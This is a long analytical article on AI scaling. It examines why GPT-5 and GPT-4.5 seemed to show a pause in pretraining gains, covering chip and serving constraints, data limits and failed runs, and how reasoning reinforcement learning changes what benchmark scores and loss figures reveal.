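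People who already used OpenAI's reasoning models saw less of a change. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 beat o3, its reasoning model from that spring, while using 50 to 80 per cent fewer output tokens, so the gain was as much in efficiency as in ability. But Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the benchmarks that people cared about in each period. As with GPT-4.5, users had already received much of the improvement through the models released in between.

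If OpenAI had kept increasing training compute a hundredfold per generation, GPT-5 would have used about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Many people who were disappointed by GPT-5 assumed that a run of roughly that size had failed, and the release seemed to confirm earlier headlines that scaling was dead.

OpenAI could hardly have carried out such a run, which would have needed about 640,000 H100 GPUs for 95 days. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and many of those were serving users.

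In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Its main explanation was that extra spending improved a model more when it went to post-training than to pretraining. If pretraining GPT-4.5 cost $200 million and post-training it cost $2 million, which are Epoch AI's illustrative figures, tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million. Epoch AI judged that, with the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

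This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5, or keep post-training a smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI says OpenAI was short of time, compute for experiments, and suitable training problems. Reasoning RL takes a lot of testing, and a bigger model takes longer to work through each problem.

OpenAI was also under pressure to release something. Some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding. You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

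OpenAI has not confirmed any of this, but GPT-5's pricing is consistent with it. GPT-5 cost developers $1.25 per million input tokens, a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's price, and $10 per million output tokens, a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's price. The lower prices suggest that GPT-5 is a much smaller model, although a company can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it on more text.

If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 could not have shown the effect of a hundredfold increase in training compute. It does show that OpenAI, after seeing GPT-4.5's results, chose to spend additional money on something other than a bigger pretraining run. But OpenAI would have made the same choice whether pretraining was still following its scaling curve or had fallen below it, as long as reasoning RL improved models more per dollar.

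### Cheaper gains and too few chips

Other companies faced the same choice, and most of them also focused on post-training smaller models. A shortage of chips made this more attractive. Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. With H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, it would take about 300,000 for 95 days. He said it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use about half its GPUs on one run for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and for serving users. Transformer reports that only xAI's Colossus site was thought large enough for a run of this size. Other companies would have had to split the run between sites, which is less efficient.

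The old schedule of a hundredfold increase in compute every two years was also becoming impossible to keep. Capacity would have to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but would still require about fivefold growth a year.

Money was a weaker constraint. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI could have paid for a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute by diverting a little more than half of that $5 billion.

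To do a larger training run, a company would have had to give up experiments it needed to learn how to train its next model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploratory research takes more compute than training the model the company finally releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that a company should use experiments to make sure its methods are right before committing to a big run.

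A shortage of chips and the availability of post-training gains that took little compute both suggest that companies would return to larger runs once they had more chips and the easy gains from reasoning RL had run out. Neither explanation implies that pretraining had stopped working. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

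### Models too large to serve

Companies also have to run their models for customers, and the chips of early 2025 were badly suited to running very large models. Unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in total. If GPT-4.5 had five times as many, as Lambert guessed, it had about 9 trillion, which would take up 9 terabytes of memory at one byte each. A standard Nvidia server held eight H100s with a total of 640 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would have needed 15 servers.

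Chips exchange data much faster within a server than between servers, so a model spread over 15 servers tends to produce text slowly and expensively. This also slows reasoning RL, in which the model writes a huge number of attempted solutions. The bottleneck could explain GPT-4.5's high price and why it had no reasoning version. Nvidia's next system connected 72 chips in one rack with about 13 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model, but few of these racks were running when GPT-4.5 came out.

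Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, and some of their systems connect much more memory than an eight-chip server. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, ranked Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 as the world's two best models that November and reported that both relied mostly on Google's and Amazon's chips for training and serving. One would expect this if memory had been holding back large models elsewhere, but neither Google nor Anthropic has published its model's size.

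Serving costs may not have been decisive, for two reasons. First, engineers can partly get around the memory limit by spreading a model across many chips. DeepSeek, for example, described serving its V3 model on groups of 320 chips in 40 servers. Second, as Epoch AI pointed out, OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it into a smaller one that was cheaper to run.

Even if serving costs were the main cause of the pause, the pause would not be evidence against the scaling laws. A large base model could reach its predicted loss and still be unprofitable until suitable hardware became available.

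### Too little good text

If good text was running short, extra compute really would buy less. The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose a developer has 30 trillion good tokens and trains on each of them once. That is about as much text as Meta used for Llama 4, and matches Aschenbrenner's estimate for Common Crawl. With the published constants, the formula predicts these falls in reducible loss from the level of a model with GPT-4's compute:

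| | Unlimited text | 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times GPT-4's compute | 30% | 27% |
| A hundred times GPT-4's compute | 51% | 40% |

The limited supply of text makes little difference at ten times GPT-4's compute, but at a hundred times it removes about a fifth of the predicted gain, a substantial loss. Since the largest known runs of 2025 used little more than 20 times GPT-4's compute, a general shortage of text probably explains only a small part of the pause.

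A shortage of good code or mathematics could still do more harm than these averages show. Epoch AI also warned that a lack of high-quality text or of problems for reinforcement learning might hold back future runs more than it expected.

### Runs that failed

Some larger runs may have gone wrong. Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. People who repeat this often leave out "broadly deployed", which makes it sound as though every run since then had failed. The claim could be true even if the GPT-4.5 run went well, because OpenAI released that model only as a preview. Patel and colleagues gave no evidence for the claim, which they used to show how well Google's chips had performed by comparison. But Palazzolo also reported that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining.

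Chen largely confirmed that pretraining had needed attention. In the Core Memory interview, recorded a few days after Gemini 3's release, he said OpenAI had spent the last half year "supercharging" its pretraining and building a strong team for it. By his account, the effort began around May 2025, about three months before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI was already returning to pretraining when many people took GPT-5 as a sign that it had given up on it. Chen also said OpenAI could now easily match Gemini 3 on pretraining, but he had an obvious interest in saying so just after a competitor's success.

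As Gwern pointed out, a run that breaks down proves little about the scaling law. Forecasters should still take such failures into account, because if larger runs fail more often, companies get less from each dollar they spend on large runs, even if the law holds for those that succeed.

OpenAI's difficulties don't seem to have been permanent. In a June interview, Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen was still arguing that pretraining is not dead. SemiAnalysis revised its own assessment in August, when Kan, Brookhart and colleagues wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026) that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model.

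## How does reinforcement learning change what a training run shows?

GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, yet it did much worse at maths than o3-mini, a far smaller model trained with reasoning RL. By 2026 nearly all leading models had gone through reasoning RL, which makes their scores poor evidence about pretraining. RL can replace pretraining compute and raise scores even when the base model stays the same. It also seems to help strong base models more than weak ones, so outsiders can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from each score.

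### How reasoning RL works

Reasoning RL starts with a model that can already attempt a problem, such as writing the billing function, and repeats a short cycle.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say eight, each with its own reasoning and code. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
2. A program called a verifier checks each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers as examples.
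3. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.
4. The updated model writes new attempts, usually at new problems, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the group's average. Here the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt scores about −0.58. These scores determine how strongly the training program raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

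The reward depends only on the final result, so it doesn't limit how long the model reasons. Attempts that test the code on an example, or start again after a mistake, pass more often. As training makes these habits more common, answers tend to get longer. Each token takes about the same amount of compute, so a 16,000-token answer takes roughly 32 times as much as a 500-token answer. The compute used to generate answers after training doesn't count as training compute, but it does affect benchmark scores.

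Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began improving faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and said it wanted more benchmarks outside programming and maths.

### Equal scores from a tenth of the pretraining

Epoch AI uses rough costs for a model like GPT-4.5 to illustrate how new reasoning techniques can replace some pretraining. With the old methods, a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. If it spends the $2 million on the new techniques instead, it can get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining, which cuts the total training cost from $202 million to $22 million.

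In Epoch AI's example, cutting pretraining makes the model worse, but better post-training makes up for it. An outsider who knew only the budgets and scores would see that the expensive model had ten times the pretraining and did no better, and might wrongly conclude that pretraining had stopped working. Applying the new post-training to the $200 million base model would presumably produce a model better than either. OpenAI seems to have traded pretraining for post-training in this way with GPT-5.

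Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. It can vary greatly. In o3-mini, for example, RL more than made up for a smaller base model in maths, but not on factual questions.

RL can even make a model worse at tasks outside the RL training. Chow and Gross-Whitaker note that models trained on human feedback to be good at chat are worse at chess than similar models that are closer to pure pretraining. This kind of RL is older than reasoning RL, but the result is another reason to doubt that a single exchange rate between RL and pretraining could hold across all tasks.

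A model's total training compute has also become less informative. Training stages differ in how much capability they give per unit of compute, as Epoch AI points out in an article on compute-based AI policies. Two companies might each use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, one with 99 per cent of it going to pretraining and the other with half going to RL. There is no reason to expect the two models to get the same scores.

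### Higher scores from the same base model

Substitution can make a useful pretraining run look worthless. People can also wrongly credit pretraining with gains that came from RL. Loss figures published in late 2026 show how big the gains from RL were at OpenAI.

In his reply to Pachocki, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which fit into a small table:

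| | Without reasoning RL | With reasoning RL |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model loss of 0.902 to 0.904 | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5; o3: 149 |
| Base-model loss of 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | Never released |

In the left-hand column, GPT-4.5, the better base model, scores 10 points more than GPT-4o. In the top row, o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 changes both the row and the column, and GPT-4.5 scores 12 points less despite being the better base model.

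Kaplan used these figures to argue against Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In his view, a model's loss tends to give "a lower bound" on its capabilities, since post-training can add a lot to them.

Reasoning RL may not account for all 22 points, because OpenAI had nearly a year between GPT-4o and o3 to improve the rest of its post-training. Anthropic's models give some idea of how much such improvements can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a base-model loss of 0.279 and score 130, 132.9 and 140.5, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a reasoning mode, so the 2.9-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came from other changes after pretraining, and some of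 the 7.6-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 may have too.

It is also uncertain whether o3 uses the same base model as GPT-4o, because OpenAI keeps this secret. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as recent base models, but its account of which reasoning models came from which is guesswork. For the comparison in the table, it is enough that the two losses are nearly equal.

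Anthropic's scores are not interchangeable with Epoch AI's. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 169.9 on Anthropic's version of the index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's. A difference between two OpenAI models on the same version is safer to use.

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. He mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort GPT-4's place in the series. If he is right, the rise in OpenAI's benchmark scores over those years was weak evidence that larger pretraining runs still improved models.

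Loss can also improve without scores improving as much. OpenAI's loss has been falling much faster since early 2026, but 机器之心 reports that Cotra and Denain found no matching acceleration in the ECI.

### Do stronger base models gain more from RL?

The number of points that reasoning RL adds probably depends on the base model, because RL can only reinforce successes that the model sometimes achieves. If the gain were the same for every base model, GPT-4.5 would gain 22 points, as GPT-4o did, and the empty cell in the table would be 159.

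If a base model solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 57 per cent chance of including at least one success. That chance falls to 8 per cent for a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and to under 1 per cent for one that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. The strongest model therefore gets something to learn from in most of its groups, while the weaker ones rarely do.

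Amodei has given a similar reason for building bigger models in the first place. Chow and Gross-Whitaker quote him as saying that earlier models were not smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The most detailed measurements come from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because they could control everything the models learned and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned models on chess puzzles, with possible lines of play written out as a kind of reasoning, and trained them with RL on puzzles with a known solution. A model got a reward only if all its moves were correct. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

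Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle-solving was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute tested and 0.99 at the largest, so RL did not remove the differences between base models. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The correlation between that gain and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84.

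Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 versions of it, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens into pretraining, and gave each the same fine-tuning followed by RL on maths problems. Versions with more pretraining again did better after the same amount of RL and improved faster.

For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of training compute for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute grew. When total compute was small, it was best to use almost all of it for pretraining, because a weak model produced too few successes for RL to reinforce. Epoch AI's tenfold saving therefore does not establish a fixed rate at which companies can keep replacing pretraining with RL.

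If the same pattern holds for leading models, GPT-4.5 with reasoning RL would have scored above 159. The larger run's benefit would then be greater than the 10-point lead GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4o before reasoning RL.

That is a very long extrapolation, since GPT-4's training used about 320,000 times as much compute as the largest pretraining run in the main chess comparison. The pattern also did not hold on easy puzzles, where the stronger models had little room left to improve. And the speed of learning depended more on the amount of pretraining data than on model size. If Lambert is right that OpenAI put most of GPT-4.5's extra compute into parameters, these results suggest a smaller benefit for RL than if OpenAI had put more of that compute into training on additional text.

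### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

Researchers also disagree about whether RL mostly draws out solutions that the base model could already produce, if only rarely, or can add abilities that the base model lacked. Pachocki's description of other techniques as "harnessing" what pretraining built is close to the first view. If that view is correct, pretraining limits what a reasoning model can do, and rising scores could hide the fact that this limit hasn't changed.

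Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning draws out abilities a model already has. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in only 1 per cent of attempts will usually solve it at least once in 256.

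An invented example with two problems shows how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 1% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 92% | 50% |

After RL, the model is far more useful to someone who asks once. But it can no longer solve problem B, which the base model would probably have solved at least once in 256 attempts.

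Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models. On six sets of maths problems, the RL versions did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts per problem. One RL model started nearly 30 per cent ahead of its base model but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

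A model given hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. The base model and the RL model each answered 25 of these problems correctly. The base model's reasoning was sound at least once on 24 of them, and the RL model's on 23. Base models also overtook RL models in coding, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

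These results concern the RL methods of early 2025, and Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that more RL and better exploration might produce new abilities. Some of the replies depend on how long training lasts. Shen and colleagues summarise a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who saw "grokking" on some problems, meaning that a model suddenly learns to solve them after a long period of little progress. An experiment that ended during that period would have missed the new ability. On other problems, training failed outright. In another reply, Yuan and colleagues argue that RL combines skills from pretraining into new ones.

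*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says that standard RL often fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve, and sometimes narrows it. It argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can widen that range. To meet its criterion, the trained model must solve problems that the base model failed to solve with the same large number of attempts.

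In the chess experiments of July 2026, Shen and colleagues compared the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three choices. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. In the larger of the models they compared, RL barely changed pass@16, and additional pretraining often improved it more than RL did.

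It is debatable whether raising the probability of such an unlikely move counts as creating a new ability. A model that plays a certain move 4 per cent of the time has nearly even odds of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues it already had the ability. But if a solution needs five such moves in a row, the model would find it only about once in ten million attempts. If RL raises the probability of each move to 80 per cent, the model finds the solution in about one attempt out of three. RL has only made the model play moves more often that it already played occasionally, yet before RL it would not have solved the puzzle in any realistic number of attempts.

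The two sides can therefore describe the same change differently, especially on long problems. Yue and colleagues stopped at about a thousand attempts, since with vastly more, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. Their results are good evidence that the RL of early 2025 mostly made models more reliable at things they could already do, but weaker evidence of a permanent limit on RL, because later studies using different problems and training methods found some gains that theirs did not.

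### Nineteen open-weight models

None of these experiments shows how much of the recent progress in released models came from better base models. Vladimir Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) for open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone measure the base model's loss directly. He used 19 reasoning models for which he could find both an ECI score and the base model. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He left out one more, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it was too big for his machine.

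Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and other material, all of it newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula with this structure:

ECI score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date of the reasoning model)

The constant c is the yearly improvement among models whose base models have the same loss. The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

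| | ECI points a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the same base-model loss | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 (95 per cent) |
| Best open-weight reasoning models | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 (90 per cent) |

Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75. So about half the pace of progress in open-weight reasoning models seems to have come from something other than lower base-model loss. Ivanov concludes that if the result also holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

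The 6.9 points combine the gains from reasoning RL with those from everything else that improved apart from the loss, such as longer answers, better fine-tuning, and training on text written by stronger models. They leave out the initial jump from adopting reasoning RL, because every model in the sample already used it. At OpenAI, that jump probably accounted for most of the 22 points gained between GPT-4o and o3 in less than a year. The other half of the progress came from lower loss, so it includes the effects of better data and model designs as well as the returns to larger runs.

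Nineteen models are a small sample for separating the effects of better base models and better post-training, because newer models tend to have both. The result changed more when Ivanov used only one company's models, though 52 per cent stayed within the error bars. His formula also assumes that a year of post-training progress adds the same number of points to a weak base model as to a strong one, which conflicts with the results of Shen and colleagues. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, particularly if companies had to stop lowering the loss and put all their effort into post-training.

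### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can measure what a larger pretraining run achieved only by testing the larger and smaller base models before any post-training or by giving both the same post-training, and most available comparisons do neither.

Testing base models alone requires measuring their loss on the same new text and adjusting for tokens as Ivanov did. Toby Ord has objected that OpenAI measures loss only on code, which recent models train on more than older ones did. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference to his own result, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that OpenAI's series is free of the problem.

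However, two base models with the same loss may not be equally good. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a developer can make the loss look worse without harming the model's final performance, for instance by changing how it shrinks the weight updates near the end of pretraining. Ivanov's more extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable even though its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

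Researchers could therefore also compare the base models' pass@k. Pass@1 would understate what a base model can do, because its first attempt is often badly formatted or nonsensical. Yue and colleagues found that with enough attempts, base models produced properly formatted solutions to hard problems even without examples in the prompt. If a tenfold run raised pass@256 on hard problems, RL would have more successes to reinforce, even if users of the base model noticed little difference.

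The other approach is to give both base models the same post-training, as Shen and colleagues did when comparing their maths models. This is difficult when the models differ greatly in size. A larger model needs more compute for each attempt, so researchers have to decide whether to give both models the same number of attempts or the same amount of RL compute. A method developed on small models may also work poorly on a large one. If stronger base models learn faster, a short run of RL will miss part of their advantage, so the comparison should cover several amounts of RL. Both models should also get the same compute for answering test questions.

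Anthropic may have come close to such a comparison in its ordinary work. 机器之心 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same group of models. Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and scores 177.4 on Anthropic's index, while Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and scores 179.4. Calculating the return on compute from those two extra points would require knowing how much more compute Fable 5.2 took.

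OpenAI could apply o3's post-training to GPT-4.5's base model and test the result against o3, a comparison missing from its 2025 models. OpenAI would have to give the larger model enough RL to see whether it learns faster.

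## Could reinforcement learning keep progress going without larger pretraining runs?

A disappointing pretraining run is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive if reasoning RL can keep improving models without better base models. It is much stronger evidence if RL's gains since 2024 came from a one-time catch-up, because progress should then soon slow to whatever pace pretraining supports.

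Using ECI scores up to August 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among models without reasoning rose by 6 points a year, while the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The newer trend had reached 162 by June 2026, and the older one would have reached 144. That 18-point difference equals almost three years of progress at the old pace. If RL accounts for all of it and stopped producing further gains, the 18 points would remain, but forecasters should expect 6 points a year from then on.

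Anthropic evidently thinks RL can still improve models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), it objects to a shared limit on pretraining loss partly because companies would shift their effort to RL, which could be more dangerous.

### Why the gains might come only once

RL started from a very small base, since all of post-training used to take only about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. A company can multiply such a small budget by ten almost for free. It can't do so many times, as this arithmetic shows:

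| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of a tenfold increase in RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 times as much |
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

Epoch AI made this argument in May 2025. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. At that rate, if a company's RL compute began at 1 per cent of its pretraining compute, the two would be equal in eight months. After that, its RL compute could grow only as fast as its total training compute, which was growing about fivefold a year for the largest known runs.

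A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, and a fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a step. If each tenfold step in RL adds the same number of points, RL's contribution to yearly progress should fall by about three-quarters once it has caught up with pretraining.

xAI may have got there first. Its launch chart for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed about as much compute going into RL as into pretraining. That is hard to square with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok 4's compute only slightly above Grok 3's and so leave room for much less RL if the two models share their pretraining. The other leading companies have not published the split, so nobody outside them can say exactly when the cheap growth ended, or whether it has.

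### What a tenfold increase in RL buys

Toby Ord argued in late 2025 that RL had used compute inefficiently from the start, and that this had been hard to see because RL began with so little compute. His estimate has four steps.

1. When OpenAI launched o1, it published a chart of the model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, against the compute it used to answer. About 100 times as much compute raised the score from 20 to 80 per cent. Ord found that climbs of this size were common, though some combinations of model and benchmark levelled off earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scaled in almost the same way on another version of AIME, and so did several OpenAI reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.
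2. A companion chart plotted the AIME score against the compute used for RL, and its line was half as steep. The same climb therefore takes twice as many tenfold steps, or 10,000 times as much RL.
3. Ord took 1,000 times as much compute for answering to be worth about as much as 100 times as much pretraining.
4. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold steps. RL needs twice as many, so matching 100 times as much pretraining takes six steps, a millionfold increase.

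By OpenAI's old standard, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to give the improvement of one GPT generation. Starting from 1 per cent of GPT-4.5's probable training compute, it would reach about 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which would cost $3.7 trillion at $2 per H100-hour.

Ord also thinks that RL mostly teaches models to make good use of longer answers. Unlike a better base model, which a company pays for once, longer answers add to its costs every time somebody asks a question.

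The millionfold figure is very sensitive to the exchange rate in the third step. Aschenbrenner cited a rate for the board game Hex at which ten times more compute in training is worth 16 times more during play. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute would be worth only 16², or 256, times more compute for answering. Doubling the number of tenfold steps from two to four squares this to about 65,000, which lowers the requirement by a factor of 15. Language models may follow neither rate.

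Reading slopes from the o1 charts is also risky. OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so Ord had to assume that the same distance meant the same multiple of compute on both. The score is a percentage on one competition, so the curve has to flatten as it nears 100. More importantly, the RL chart seems to follow one model trained with one method. A company that spends ten times as much on RL usually also collects new problems, builds better verifiers and improves the method, so its real gains should be larger than the chart implies.

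OpenAI's released models allow a rough check. Between o1 and o3, whose base models have almost the same loss, a tenfold increase in compute came with 4.4 more points on Epoch AI's index and 6.5 more on Anthropic's version. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, more pretraining came with gains of about 9 and 10 points on the two indexes. If pretraining compute also grew tenfold, that increase brought the same gain as 1.5 to 2 tenfold increases in RL compute. If GPT-4o had already used three times GPT-4's compute, so that pretraining compute grew only about threefold, a tenfold increase in pretraining would match three or four in RL.

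Ord's estimate implies a ratio of three, which is within this range. Both comparisons include other improvements, so the exact ratio means little. But in every version of the calculation, RL compute had to grow by a larger factor than pretraining compute to produce the same gain, which was worthwhile only while scaling up RL was cheap.

### RL curves that flatten

Controlled experiments suggest that no single slope describes RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, training models on problems with checkable answers and recording how often they solved problems held out from training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

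R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after RL compute C, and R₀ is the rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 80, with B equal to 1:

| RL compute | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
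|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of C_mid | 25.5% | – |
| C_mid | 50.0% | 24.5 points |
| Ten times C_mid | 74.5% | 24.5 points |
| A hundred times C_mid | 79.4% | 4.9 points |

Someone who measured only the middle of this run would expect another 24.5 points from the last step, or would conclude that RL hardly works if they measured only the end. Khatri and colleagues did better by fitting a curve to the early part of a stable run, which predicted the later part well. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours.

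Many changes in method affected only how fast a model approached its performance ceiling, but longer answers and a bigger model raised the ceiling itself. The bigger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance using a sixth of the RL compute. This agrees with the chess and maths experiments of Shen and colleagues, in which better-pretrained models gained more from RL.

So RL on a fixed base model and a fixed kind of problem eventually stops producing gains, but a company can switch to harder problems, on which the model again has a lot of room to improve. The model must be able to solve these problems at least occasionally, and the company needs a reliable way to check the answers. These experiments did not test whether developers can keep producing such problems and checks, and their longest run used on the order of a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute.

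### Are the gains just costlier answers?

If Ord is right about longer answers, scores might be improving simply because each answer costs more to produce. A company can't raise that cost tenfold every year for long, so this would be another kind of one-time gain.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks that most recent progress probably does not come from such unsustainable spending. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. Redwood looked at whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than that.

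Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person one hour and cost $100 in wages, and running it costs $5. Four months later it can do two-hour tasks, which cost $200 in wages. If its running cost doubles to $10, it still costs 5 per cent as much as the person. But if its running cost doubles every two months, it rises to $20, or 10 per cent. After two years at those rates, the model could do 64-hour tasks, but running it would cost more than $20,000 for work that a person would do for $6,400, so employers would have little use for such progress.

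Redwood Research's conclusion makes it unlikely that the faster trend comes mainly from spending more on each answer. The other half of the catch-up argument could still be right, because RL training compute may have grown in a way that companies can't repeat.

### Did the trend bend, and has it bent back?

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index based on mathematics benchmarks, and another based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the data before a cut-off date, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test.

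For three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so it's unclear from these data whether there was a single change of pace or the start of a longer acceleration. The data also can't isolate the effect of RL, because within a few months companies had begun using more RL, letting models write out their reasoning, and using more compute to produce answers.

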